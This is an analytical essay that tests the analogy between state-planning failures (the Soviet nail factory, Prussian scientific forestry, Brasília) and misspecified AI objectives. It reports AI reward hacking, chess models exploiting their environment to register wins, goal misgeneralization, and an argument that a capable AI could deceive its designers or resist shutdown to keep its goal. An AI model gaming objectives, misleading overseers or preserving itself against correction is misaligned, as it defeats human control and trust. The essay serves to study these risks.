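# Where the comparison between planning failures and misspecified AI objectives breaks down

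## The fragility argument and the planning failures compared with it

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people want. One long-standing worry in the field is that a designer will give an AI system a misspecified objective, which leaves out or distorts part of what the designer wants, and that a capable system will pursue it with bad results. Writers on alignment often illustrate this danger with failures of state planning, such as Soviet factories that met their quotas with useless goods, or forests that officials planted for timber alone. "State planners" here means the officials and agencies that set targets for, or redesign, an economy, a landscape or a population.

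The comparison is attractive because state planning left a long record, while nobody can yet observe what a machine far more capable than people would do with a slightly wrong objective. But a Soviet ministry is very different from an AI system, so its failures are evidence about AI only if AI shares their cause.

### From one missing value to a worthless future

The claim about AI usually comes from two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner wants it to get his mother out of a burning building. The device takes no instructions in English, so he identifies her by a photograph and sets the goal of increasing her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body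 far from the centre. If he adds a condition against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Human rescuers need no such conditions, because blowing up the building would never occur to them as a plan. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

The story illustrates the complexity of value, the idea that what people want has many parts and no short description captures them all. The owner wants his mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatized, and he would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but perhaps not a stranger. Yudkowsky put the point in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, which for human values is finite but not small. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, finds the same difficulty in ordinary shopping. A buyer weighs price, safety, sustainability,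 looks and much else, and even with a fixed list of criteria could not tell whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times.

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that a single error can ruin a description of human values, whereas another long description, such as a telephone directory, is still useful with one wrong number. The essay's best-known example is boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with almost all human values except that one would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Everything in that experience might be something people value, yet the future would be close to worthless. In another of the essay's examples, a mind has the feeling of discovery, or of helping a friend, without discovering anything or having a friend to help.

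Set out as premises and a conclusion, the fragility argument runs as follows.

1. What people value has many parts, and no short description captures all of them.
2. For some of those parts, losing just one removes nearly all the value from an outcome.
3. A powerful optimizer brings about whatever scores highest on its objective, and a part of value missing from the objective counts for nothing in the search.
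4. The optimizer has no reason to restore the missing part, because by the standard of its own objective nothing is missing.

Therefore, a powerful optimizer whose objective omits or distorts such a part will produce outcomes with little or no value.

Premise 2 is narrower than many retellings of it. Yudkowsky wrote that some single omissions would destroy all value and others would not. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. The phrase "slightly wrong values" can therefore mislead. Omitting boredom looks like a slight error because boredom is one item among a great many, but the harm depends on which item is omitted.

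Premise 4 answers the objection that a superintelligent machine would notice its mistake. Yudkowsky replies that noticing a mistake requires a criterion, and that the criterion by which endless repetition is a mistake exists in human brains. He also doesn't expect boredom to arise in every capable mind. A machine that maximizes some quantity explores only as long as exploring helps increase that quantity, then repeats the best option it has found. This reply is most convincing for a machine without rivals, because continued competition might keep exploration worthwhile for much longer.

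The conclusion is conditional. Turning it into a forecast requires separate evidence that designers will give a powerful AI an objective with a fatal omission. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at that small target. A narrow range of good outcomes therefore does not make a good outcome improbable. The researcher Katja Grace raises a related doubt with the example of programs that learn to generate human faces. Heylighen thinks that language models already absorb human values from the text they learn from.

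Much of this dispute concerns value identification, the problem of obtaining a usable function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from worthless ones. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the Outcome Pump story as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand or predict human values. He wrote that the story is about how much an AI would have to value, regardless of what it understands.

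### Proxies, indicators and Goodhart's law

Almost nobody can pursue what they want directly, so people use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A proxy written down as a number to be met, such as tonnes of nails or tests passed, is an indicator. For example, parents want children to understand things, exam scores are a proxy for understanding, and a required pass rate is an indicator. Once the score becomes the target, teachers start teaching to the test.

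This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal once people or machines pursue it as a target. Bloom and Nesov, in *Goodhart's Law*, summarize four mechanisms that Scott Garrabrant distinguished, and all of them can occur in the same school:

- In the regressional form, selecting for the proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal: the top scorers include pupils who were lucky on the day.
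- In the causal form, someone changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Drill in examination technique raises scores and leaves understanding where it was.
- The extremal form appears far from ordinary conditions. A school that spends every lesson on past papers is unlike any of the schools in which high scores used to go with good teaching.
- In the adversarial form, other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as when a teacher who wants a bonus leaks the questions.

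Goodhart's law is a much weaker claim than the fragility argument. It predicts that the proxy and the goal will diverge, but not by how much. Pupils who spend a year preparing for a test, for example, usually still learn something. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found this divergence well established in economics, education, healthcare and AI systems. In one case, OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and the agent circled endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing. This is called reward hacking, which means achieving a high score on a training or test objective in ways the designers did not intend. Hadshar found no catastrophic cases in AI as of 2023, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, still describe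 most published examples as benign.

What might carry a system from ordinary Goodhart effects to the loss of nearly everything is optimization strength, meaning how thoroughly it searches the available actions for those that score highest on its objective. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, make this a variable, *k*. An agent with the value function *g* faces a set of possible states of the world, each with some starting probability *p*. In one of their examples the agent changes the probability of a state *x* to

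*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) e^(*k*·*g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*) e^(*k*·*g*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all states *y*. At *k* = 0 nothing changes. As *k* grows, probability drains into the states that *g* scores highest.

They also describe a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People value letting both trains run straight on at 0.9, diverting only one train at 0.7, diverting only the other at 0.4, and diverting both, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent's values are the same, except that it values the crash at 1. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the formula gives an expected human value of 0.5 at *k* = 0, 0.49 at *k* = 1, about 0.26 at *k* = 10, and below 0.01 at *k* = 50. The error in the objective is the same throughout, but it barely lowers the expected human value when the optimizer is weak.

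Cross and colleagues prove that such errors are hard to exclude. Even if training guarantees that the agent's values closely match human values on all but a tiny share of possible states, in a continuous world some value function always meets that guarantee and is still catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization of it drives human value to its minimum. One example is the human value function with a thin spike added at the worst state. The proof shows only that such functions exist. Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they concede that the spiked function is not especially natural.

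Less contrived errors can also do damage. In another example from the same paper, a restaurant agent's objective includes both things its owners care about, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weights them differently. For some weightings, the best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a similar result for rewarding a means as if it were an end. In its model, reaching the true goal gives a large reward *M*, after which the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers' proxy also gives *M*/20 for sitting at a stepping stone on the way, the best policy under that proxy is to stay there for good. One can imagine a designer making that mistake, though the result again depends on a model built to display it.

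### Two kinds of planning failure

The historical cases that writers set beside this argument fall into two kinds, and they are easy to run together.

One such planning failure is indicator gaming, in which a state planner sets a numerical target and the people whose work it measures meet it in a way that defeats its purpose. Bloom and Nesov repeat a Soviet story about a factory that was graded on how many shoes it made and so started making tiny ones. The better-known version is about nails. In both versions, the factory does the optimizing and cheats the planner.

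The other kind of planning failure can be called simplification. Here the planner reshapes the world around a few quantities that it can measure, as foresters did when they replaced mixed woods with trees grown for timber. This harms whatever the planner did not measure, even if nobody cheats. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for the aim of making people and land simple enough for a distant administration to see and count.

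In Garrabrant's terms, indicator gaming is mainly adversarial, because the manager uses the indicator to pursue a goal of his own, such as a bonus. Simplification looks closer to the extremal form. Timber yield may be a good indicator of the condition of an ordinary forest, but a much weaker one for a plantation designed to maximize yield.

Marklund and colleagues describe AI risk in terms of a designer who has preferences, an agent that pursues an approximation of them, and an environment in which the agent acts. Their scheme helps match the roles in the historical cases to those in AI.

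| Question | Indicator gaming, in history | Indicator gaming, in AI | Simplification, in history | Simplification, in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the objective? | State planner | Human designers | State planner, for its own purposes | Human designers |
| Who optimizes it? | Factory manager | The AI | State planner | The AI |
| Who carries out the plan? | Manager and workers | The AI | Foresters, farmers, local officials | The AI, or people and machines under its direction |
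| Who can correct it? | State planner, by changing the indicator | Human designers, by changing the objective | State planner, if news of the harm arrives | Human designers, if they can still overrule the AI |

In cases of indicator gaming, the state corresponds to the human designers and the factory manager to the AI. In cases of simplification, the state corresponds to the AI, and humanity to the villagers or the forest. A writer who switches between the two without saying so can give the imagined AI both the manager's cunning and the state's power. Factory managers had little power outside their factories, and state planners often knew little about local conditions. A future AI could conceivably have both the power and the knowledge, but neither kind of case shows what happens when one agent does.

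Simplification is also an imperfect match for a misspecified objective. A planner who wanted timber and planted for timber gave no faulty instructions to anyone. Such a case may show what a powerful agent with a narrow objective does to everyone else, but it is not evidence of how designers fail when they try to pass their own values to a machine.

### Which way a difference cuts

Whether a difference between planners and AI systems weakens the comparison depends on what caused the harm and what limited it. If weak and fairly humane planners did great harm because they pursued a narrow objective, a stronger and less humane optimizer might do more harm with a similar objective, and the historical case would be a low estimate. If the harm instead came from something AI lacks, perhaps an official's fear of his superiors, the case is not evidence about AI's safety either way. If planners held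 back because they could see people suffering, it matters a great deal whether an AI would have any comparable reason to stop.

Of the differences, optimization strength seems to favour the fragility argument most clearly, as the railway numbers show. But in Marklund and colleagues' model, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, and an agent that acts at random is safe. Their example is a coding agent for an electricity grid, which would need considerable skill even to get a software change accepted, let alone to cause a disaster. They also prove, under their conditions, that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes from the same imperfect objective. Historians, by contrast, often blame planning disasters on ignorance. The test in each case is whether the plan met its own target. A plan that did so and still left people worse off is evidence about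 misspecified objectives. If the plan missed its target, a better optimizer with the same objective might have avoided that particular failure.

Human planners also differ from the Outcome Pump in having common sense and shared values. A manager who ships tiny shoes knows what shoes are for, so his case shows that understanding a purpose does not guarantee serving it, which is also the point of Yudkowsky's 2024 note. But as a human being, he presumably would not do just anything for a bonus, while the Outcome Pump has no such limits. Where an AI trained on human writing and human judgements falls between the two is an empirical question, and the answer could strengthen or weaken the comparison.

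The source of the objective can also differ. A quota is one number that an official wrote down, whereas a present-day AI system may learn from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score the system's outputs, which can reflect a very large number of comparisons. Marklund and colleagues measure roughly how much information an agent's objective carries about its designers' true preferences, using the mutual information between the two, in bits. By that measure, a quota carries very little. If a learned objective carries enough, the failures of quotas are poor evidence about it. However, Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount needed for safety is impractically large, and that their results cover learned objectives as well as handwritten ones.

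The last difference is the correction loop, the steps by which someone notices an error, reports it, acts on it and reverses it. State planners had such loops, though often bad ones, and could change an indicator once its effects became too embarrassing. The fragility argument assumes that no one repairs the objective in time. Yudkowsky's story illustrates how that could happen. The makers of the Outcome Pump wanted it to avoid outcomes its user would regret, so they gave it a regret button and assigned a very low score to any future in which the user presses it. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him, which satisfies the specification without avoiding an outcome he would regret.

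## The Soviet nail factory: who was optimizing, and what they knew

The usual example of indicator gaming is a Soviet nail factory. Planners in Moscow give it a target for the number of nails, and it makes huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. They change the target to weight, and it makes a few enormous nails, which are also useless. In some versions, the planners then reward the value of the output, and the factory makes solid gold nails.

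People have repeated the story of the Soviet nail factory so often that it is treated as history. How much of it happened matters for the comparison with AI. What the factory's manager knew and wanted also matters, because the comparison puts an AI system in his place.

### What alignment writers take from the story

By 2010, people who discussed rationality and AI on web forums were treating the nail factory as the most famous example of Goodhart's law. In their account, superiors want something they cannot easily define, so they pick a number that has so far gone along with it and set that as a target for their subordinates. A conscientious subordinate may see what the superiors want and suggest a better number, but few do. Those who pursue only the number get ahead of colleagues who also try to serve its purpose, and the number becomes a worse measure of that purpose. The forum users applied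 this lesson to institutions everywhere, including those in market economies. The best available remedy seemed to be human discretion, with someone constantly checking that the number still matched the purpose, but this takes too much labour to work on a large scale.

Bloom and Nesov apply the law directly to AI and warn against having a powerful AI optimize even a generally good proxy for what humans care about. They use the shoe factory only to show that proxies break down.

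In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the two-stage nail story, which they call apocryphal, to argue that the better an AI is at achieving its given goal, the more likely it is to do so in a way its designers did not intend. If designers want A but cannot formalize it, they may give the AI an approximation, B. At first, optimizing for B also improves A. Past some level of optimization, A gets worse while B keeps improving. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

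The nail story is a poor illustration of the claim about power. The factory is no more capable in the second stage than in the first; only its target changes. Making small nails also takes little ingenuity, so the proxy fails at once, under quite weak optimization. A better illustration would have two managers with the same quota, where the cleverer one produced worse nails. The claim may well be true, and the railway example in the previous section is a simple model of it, but the nail factory is not evidence for it.

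### What the record supports

The image of the giant nail comes from a cartoon that *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine, printed, probably in 1954. It shows a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs a nail like that, and the manager replies that this doesn't matter. The main thing, he says, is that the factory has fulfilled its nail plan in one go.

In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* reported the nail story as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. According to *Newsweek*, the manager beat his quota by making only small nails. When a construction trust complained that it could not get large ones, the planners switched the quota from number to weight, and he began making only large nails. He never made medium nails, because they helped with neither quota. The magazine may have printed the joke as news, but its version is more believable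 than the later legend because the nails are ordinary and the builders' problem was that they could not get the sizes they needed.

There is better evidence for other goods. The economist Alec Nove described the general problem in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), a year after the *Newsweek* report. Steel mills made sheet too heavy because planners set their targets in tonnes, and a mill that accepted orders for thin sheet risked missing its plan. Lorries made useless journeys to run up tonne-kilometres. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about chandeliers that were too heavy, again because of targets in tonnes, and about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way for furniture makers to reach a target in roubles. There is also a plausible story similar to the one about tiny shoes. One factory reportedly made 100,000 pairs for young boys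 instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could make more pairs from the leather it had and earn a bonus.

Some of these examples are also partly anecdotal, but they come from several industries and work in the same way. The target fixed one quantity and left another open, and managers adjusted whatever was open. If the target was in tonnes, they could choose the thickness, and if it was in pairs, they could choose the size. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the general point that when a proxy omits features that matter, optimization can sacrifice a great deal of them for a tiny gain in the proxy.

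However, most of the goods in the better-attested cases were of some use. Steel sheet that was too heavy could still be used, and boys could wear the boys' shoes. The losses were wasted material and shortages of whatever the factories did not make. By the official figures, annual output of leather footwear rose from 356 million pairs in 1958 to 486 million in 1965, short of the planned 515 million. Those figures probably overstate the industry's performance because they count pairs, the suspect indicator, but it is hard to believe that nobody could wear the shoes. The useless nail, which makes the story resemble the fragility argument, is the part with the weakest evidence. The record does support the weaker claim, Goodhart's law.

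The planners knew about the gap and kept trying to close it. They instructed factories to meet users' needs, and they made bonuses depend on the assortment of goods, on costs and on the wage bill as well as on quantity. Each addition caused its own distortion. Pressure to cut costs, for instance, often kept factories from making a better product. Adding indicators also made them more likely to conflict. Dropping some of them did not help much either, because factories tended to stop making anything that was missing from the plan, such as frying pans or electric irons.

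The planners were in a similar position to the Outcome Pump's owner, who rules out explosions and then sees his mother fall from a window. So their experience supports the view that patching a short list of targets is a bad way to specify what people want. But unlike him, they could try again the following year after seeing the result.

### A manager with interests of his own

In this comparison, the planner stands in for the human designers and the manager for the AI. Economists would call their relationship a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer or a ministry, relies on an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose conduct it cannot fully observe or specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, consider this problem a clear analogue of AI alignment.

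The nail manager, like the maker of tiny shoes, knew what his product was for, but managers earned their bonuses almost entirely by fulfilling the plan. If useful nails had paid better, he would presumably have made them. The planners and the manager had a conflict of interest, and both understood the situation.

Many versions of the fragility argument concern a different kind of agent, an AI with no aim except to raise the indicator. Such an AI would make tiny nails solely to increase the number of nails.

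The manager and the literal optimizer might behave alike in the first month, but the manager has good reason to stop once he has met the target, or perhaps beaten it by a little. Soviet planners based new targets largely on past performance, so a spectacular result one year could bring an impossible quota the next. He also has a life outside the factory, and he wants other things besides his bonus. For a literal optimizer, one more nail is always an improvement. If it were powerful enough, it would have a reason to take the steel that other people wanted for bridges and sofas. On this point the historical case is much milder than the one that worries alignment writers, and the difference strengthens the fragility argument, provided that somebody builds an AI with such an aim.

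The factory manager and a literal optimizer would also deceive for different reasons. The manager hides what his factory could produce because he wants an easier quota. A literal optimizer would mislead its designers only if doing so led to more nails. It often might, since designers who saw what was happening would change the objective or turn the system off. Bengio and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that almost any goal can give a capable AI a reason to preserve itself. But that is a prediction about strategic planning by an AI, and the manager's self-interest does not confirm it.

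In a third possibility, which is closer to how companies now train AI systems, the AI understands what its designers intend, but they train it on a score. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The ministry hired a man whose interests had already formed, whereas training helps form whatever aims the AI has, and those aims need not match the score.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the score was correct. Researchers trained an agent in a video game and rewarded it if and only if it collected a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. It had learned a goal that produced the right behavior during training but not afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and the nail story has no counterpart to it. A properly inspected quota for exactly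 the right nails would have made the manager produce them. An AI trained on the corresponding reward might still learn the wrong goal, which is a reason to worry more than the nail story suggests. The same gap between reward and goal also gives some reassurance, since an AI trained on a crude score might, with luck, learn to care about the purpose behind it.

An AI that knew what its designers intended but pursued the score anyway would look much like the manager from outside. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI realizes that it is acting against people's wishes and does not care. But the manager's indifference had a known cause, his bonus, which the ministry could have changed. An AI's indifference would come from its training, and its designers might not know which part of the training was responsible.

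### How people kept bad plans working

Managers used their discretion to keep factories running as well as to cheat. Soviet plans were often inconsistent, and some were impossible to carry out. The supply plan frequently failed to match the production plan, so a factory might have orders for goods but no materials to make them. After Khrushchev's reorganization of 1957, an enterprise could receive instructions from several departments at once. If everyone had followed the plan exactly, much of industry would have stopped.

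Informal dealings usually kept production going. The American economist Joseph Berliner described them in the 1950s, drawing on interviews with people who had left the Soviet Union. Managers traded favours through personal connections, a practice known as *blat*, and sent agents called *tolkachi*, or "pushers", to chase up supplies. They also built what Berliner called a safety factor into their plans by asking for more materials than they needed and understating what they could produce. When supplies arrived late in the month, workers "stormed" the target with long overtime, substitute materials and improvised tools, producing goods that were often of poor quality.

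Many of these dealings broke the rules, and some were indistinguishable from corruption. The authorities worried that informal links made theft and embezzlement easier, and in 1961 they introduced the death penalty for a range of economic offences. A manager who hoarded steel was protecting his own factory rather than helping the planners, and presumably made the shortage worse for another factory. But the dealings mostly moved materials to places where people could use them, which the plan alone had failed to do.

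Western workplaces depend on the same discretion. Their rules work on ordinary days because workers know when to bend them and what to add. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow every regulation to the letter and do nothing more, and production slows or stops. James C. Scott gives the example of Paris taxi drivers, who protested by obeying the entire traffic code and brought traffic to a halt.

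A literal-minded AI would be like a workforce on a permanent work-to-rule strike, except that it would have no withheld knowledge with which to resume normal work. This suggests that the Soviet record understates how badly the plan's indicators would have worked as instructions to a machine, because people who knew what steel and shoes were for spent their working lives making up for the plan's mistakes. In this respect, the difference between managers and machines strengthens the fragility argument.

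The inference has limits, though. A striker who works to rule does the minimum and doesn't search for loopholes, so the tactic shows how much the rules omit but not what a strong optimizer would do with the omissions. Some of the harm managers did also came from their private interests. An AI without those interests might neither repair the plan nor game it, and the Soviet evidence alone can't show which effect would be larger.

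### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare gaps in an AI's reward function to gaps in a contract, which is incomplete if it does not specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. They think human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. Bengio and colleagues, who cite their work, explain that a complete specification is out of reach because it could require designers to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. They accept that safety must therefore rest on less than a full guarantee, as in aviation, where the standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can yet quantify the risks from AI in this way.

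People manage with incomplete contracts because courts, trade customs and the prospect of future business help fill the gaps. Suppose a builder orders ten tonnes of nails and the supplier delivers one ten-tonne nail. The builder would refuse to pay, and a court would almost certainly side with him even if the contract did not mention size, since everyone in the trade knows what builders mean by nails. The supplier knows it too and wants another order next year, so he wouldn't deliver the giant nail even without a clause forbidding it.

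An AI's reward function may have no such backing. If it mentions only weight, no court will supply the missing terms before training pushes the system towards making the giant nail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can replicate the cognitive processes people use to connect an incomplete contract with the structure around it.

The Soviet factory suggests that human understanding is not enough to prevent the failures caused by a badly specified target. Human contracts work because the parties know what others expect and also have some reason to comply, such as conscience, reputation or the threat of a lawsuit. The factory manager had the relevant cognitive abilities and knew the norms of the trade, but he did not have enough reason to follow them. He had little to lose by ignoring them because his customers could not easily buy elsewhere, and the system responded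 to orders from above rather than to complaints from below.

It is much less plausible that today's language models lack the knowledge as well, though in 2018 it was natural to suppose that an AI would. A model asked to draft an order for ten tonnes of nails can explain that a builder will want a mixture of sizes, and why a single giant nail would not do. It can also state many legal and social norms that no designer wrote into its objective. To that extent, the literal optimizer, which needs a separate condition to rule out each absurdity, is a bad model of such systems, and so is the work-to-rule strike.

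It is less clear what would replace the supplier's reasons to comply, since a language model does not risk losing a lawsuit or a customer. Its designers can reject its work, retrain it or withdraw it, which serves some of the same purpose if somebody notices the fault. Like courts, though, designers usually act after the event. That is good enough for a bad batch of nails, which the supplier can replace, but not for irreversible harm. To prevent such harm, the model has to act on the missing terms without waiting for a penalty, and its ability to state them does not show that it will.

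Some evidence suggests that it may not. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes an experiment in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to win against a chess engine. They often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play. These models can recite the rules of chess, yet they passed over the intended way of winning much as the manager passed over useful nails.

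However, the manager and the chess models resemble each other only in their behavior. The manager's bonus scheme explained why he made the wrong nails, and changing the scheme would have changed the nails. The chess models may have interpreted "win" as permission to use any means, in which case a clearer instruction might be enough. Or training may have left them with a tendency to put results above rules, in which case clearer instructions could fail and the designers would have to change the training. The nail story can't help decide between these explanations, because people who tell it assume a motive that everybody recognizes.

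## The scientific forest: was the objective wrong?

The scientific forest went wrong without anyone having to cheat. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony planted what they meant to plant, and the results pleased them for most of a century. It isn't obvious that they optimized the wrong objective.

The story comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials traditionally divided a state forest into one plot for each year the trees took to grow, and cut one plot a year. They could not predict their income because their maps were poor and the most valuable trees were unevenly spread. By the late eighteenth century, they also feared that wood was running out. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a pioneer of the new forestry, sent assistants through a sample plot to put a nail in every tree. The nails came in five colours, one for each size of tree, and he used the number left over to work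 out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated how much timber a standard tree contained, and foresters used tables of these figures to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

Foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They favoured Norway spruce. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was so profitable that few foresters wanted the mixed forest back. But peasants lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines, and later crops of spruce grew less well. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. He thinks the first crop did well largely because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Historians dispute parts of this account, including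 whether wood was scarce and how rigidly foresters applied their methods.

### From the forest to algorithms

Readers interested in AI learned of the forest mainly from Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex. In his version, planners replace the forest with a grid of spruces, the nearby villages collapse, the trees are stunted after a generation, and everyone responsible gets promoted. He leaves out the decades of good harvests. Without them the story no longer illustrates Goodhart's law, because the timber gets worse along with everything else.

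Alexander drew a lesson about people. He doubted that clever outsiders with general methods could do better than practitioners in fields with centuries of accumulated practical knowledge. He was more hopeful about neglected subjects such as existential risk, where outsiders had no such tradition to override.

Critics of present-day software have applied Scott more directly. Ali Alkhatib's *To Live in Their Utopia* (2021) argues that an algorithmic system works from an abridged map of the world and imposes that map on people, punishing those who don't fit it. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, quotes Alkhatib's complaint that the people most affected cannot challenge the map. Henry Farrell's *High Modernism made our world*, written just after Scott's death in 2024, compares the state planners of the 1960s with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who believed that algorithms and objective functions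 would make the world more efficient and harmonious. Farrell says that his earlier work with Marion Fourcade, *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, considers how machine learning's classifications resemble the older categories of bureaucracies and markets, and how they differ.

In *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, Raghavan and Schneier give examples of people adapting to software. Some restaurants call themselves "Thai Food Near Me" so that mapping apps will find them, and songwriters put the chorus near the start of a song to take advantage of Spotify's algorithms. These examples are closer to another case from Scott's book, quoted by Alexander, than to the forest. French officials once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, as a proxy for size. Peasants then built houses with very few openings, and the damage to their health lasted for more than a century. The songwriters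 and the peasants were both gaming an indicator, which nobody did in the forest.

All these criticisms concern what companies and public agencies do with software now. A benefits office that misjudges claimants because of a bad classifier is still a state planner, and a court or a minister can still order it to stop. The fragility argument concerns an AI that pursues an objective of its own and that people can no longer overrule. Either Alkhatib's criticism of existing systems or the fragility argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

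### What the foresters wanted

The forest is a case of a misspecified objective only if somebody gave the foresters an objective that differed from what that person wanted. The obvious candidate is the crown. Scott says, with what he calls slight exaggeration, that the crown's interest in forests came down to a single number, the annual revenue from timber. The foresters' stated goal was the "greatest possible constant volume of wood". Volume is a proxy for revenue, and the two could have diverged, for example if an oversupply of spruce had lowered the price. But Scott doesn't report that they did, and says that commercial and bureaucratic logic were the same in this case. The crown seems to have got roughly what it asked for, at least from the first crop.

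The scientific forest did not serve the peasants, but the crown had not asked the foresters to serve them. Before scientific forestry, peasants had used leaves for fodder and thatch, branches for fencing and hop poles, and bark for medicines and tanning. Officials almost certainly knew this, since they policed poaching and worried that a shortage would drive peasants to steal firewood on a large scale. They presumably left these uses out of the plan because they brought in no revenue. The crown's interests conflicted with those of its subjects, and stating the crown's wishes more carefully would not have resolved that conflict.

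Alexander similarly summarizes the larger schemes in the book as usually failing by the humanitarian standards that planners professed, but succeeding in giving the state control. Soviet collective farms wasted a great deal and ruined land, yet for nearly sixty years they let the state take grain from the countryside and keep the rural population in place.

Inferring an aim from a result is risky. A scheme can increase the state's control even if the officials behind it wanted better harvests. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, describe modern forestry as an Enlightenment project meant both to gain control over land and people and to harness resources. They also point out that German forests never had a central administration outside the Nazi period and communist East Germany. "The planner" was therefore many officials in many states, who may not have shared a single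 aim.

To the extent that the conflict was real, the forest shows how a narrow objective harms outsiders, not how hard it is to specify what one wants. The damage was limited because the state could not police large forests, and people living nearby went on grazing animals, making charcoal and taking firewood. A stronger optimizer than the state might have stopped them.

The later spruce crops declined for a different reason, because the foresters had a false model of the forest. They treated soil, insects and fungi as fixed while changing almost everything those things depended on. Their stands of one species and one age were also more exposed to storms and pests. The foresters wanted a constant volume of wood, so the poor second and third crops were failures by their own standard. With a better model and the same objective, they would presumably have left more dead wood on the ground and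 mixed in other species, because the timber needed them. They would not have saved the villagers' fodder unless that also helped the trees. Greater competence would have prevented the decline in timber but might have made the villagers' losses worse.

The German foresters' next steps fit this explanation. In a program they called "forest hygiene", they put up boxes for birds that had nested in hollow trees, raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to tend, and reintroduced several species of spider. But they kept planting a single species of conifer. They were replacing the parts of the old forest that timber turned out to depend on, and they had no reason, given their objective, to replace the rest.

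The decline may have been smaller than Scott suggests. According to a review published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the first serious evidence of a possible fall in spruce yields appeared in Germany in the 1920s, but later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. When the review appeared, European forests were generally growing faster than they had fifty years earlier. Evans, a forestry researcher, examined the reported cases and found few demonstrable and widespread declines between successive crops, apart from those blamed on pollution or disease. Faster growth may have causes other than good forestry. Still, if the planted forests mostly kept producing timber, the plan largely met its target, and the main harm left in Scott's account is the loss to the peasants.

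The objective could still be called misspecified if the state ought to have been acting for its subjects, because timber revenue was a very poor summary of what they valued. But an eighteenth-century king did not see himself as the peasants' agent, so this describes what he should have wanted rather than what he did want.

Brasília is a much closer match for a misspecified objective than the forest is. Brazil hired three students of the architect Le Corbusier to build a new capital on almost empty land. Le Corbusier believed that planners could calculate human needs, such as light, space and travelling time, and that a city's future residents had nothing useful to add. In the passages of Scott that Alexander quotes, residents complain that Brasília has no street corners, meaning places where homes, shops and cafés come together. If its planners wanted a good life for the residents, they had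 left out an important part of it. Twenty years after its construction, the planned city was only half full, while almost a million people lived in the suburbs around it. The outcome was disappointing rather than worthless, partly because people could live somewhere else.

### Scott's four conditions for disaster

Scott did not think that a narrow plan was enough to cause a catastrophe. As Alexander summarizes the theory, disaster requires a combination of four conditions:

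1. administrative simplification, by a state that wants its population and territory to be legible;
2. a high-modernist ideology, which is an overconfident faith in redesigning society on scientific lines;
3. an authoritarian state that can use coercion to carry out the design;
4. a civil society too weak to resist.

Scott's main examples are Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. The German forest does not fully meet the conditions. In the book's third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott presents forestry as an early form of an ambition that later became far more comprehensive.

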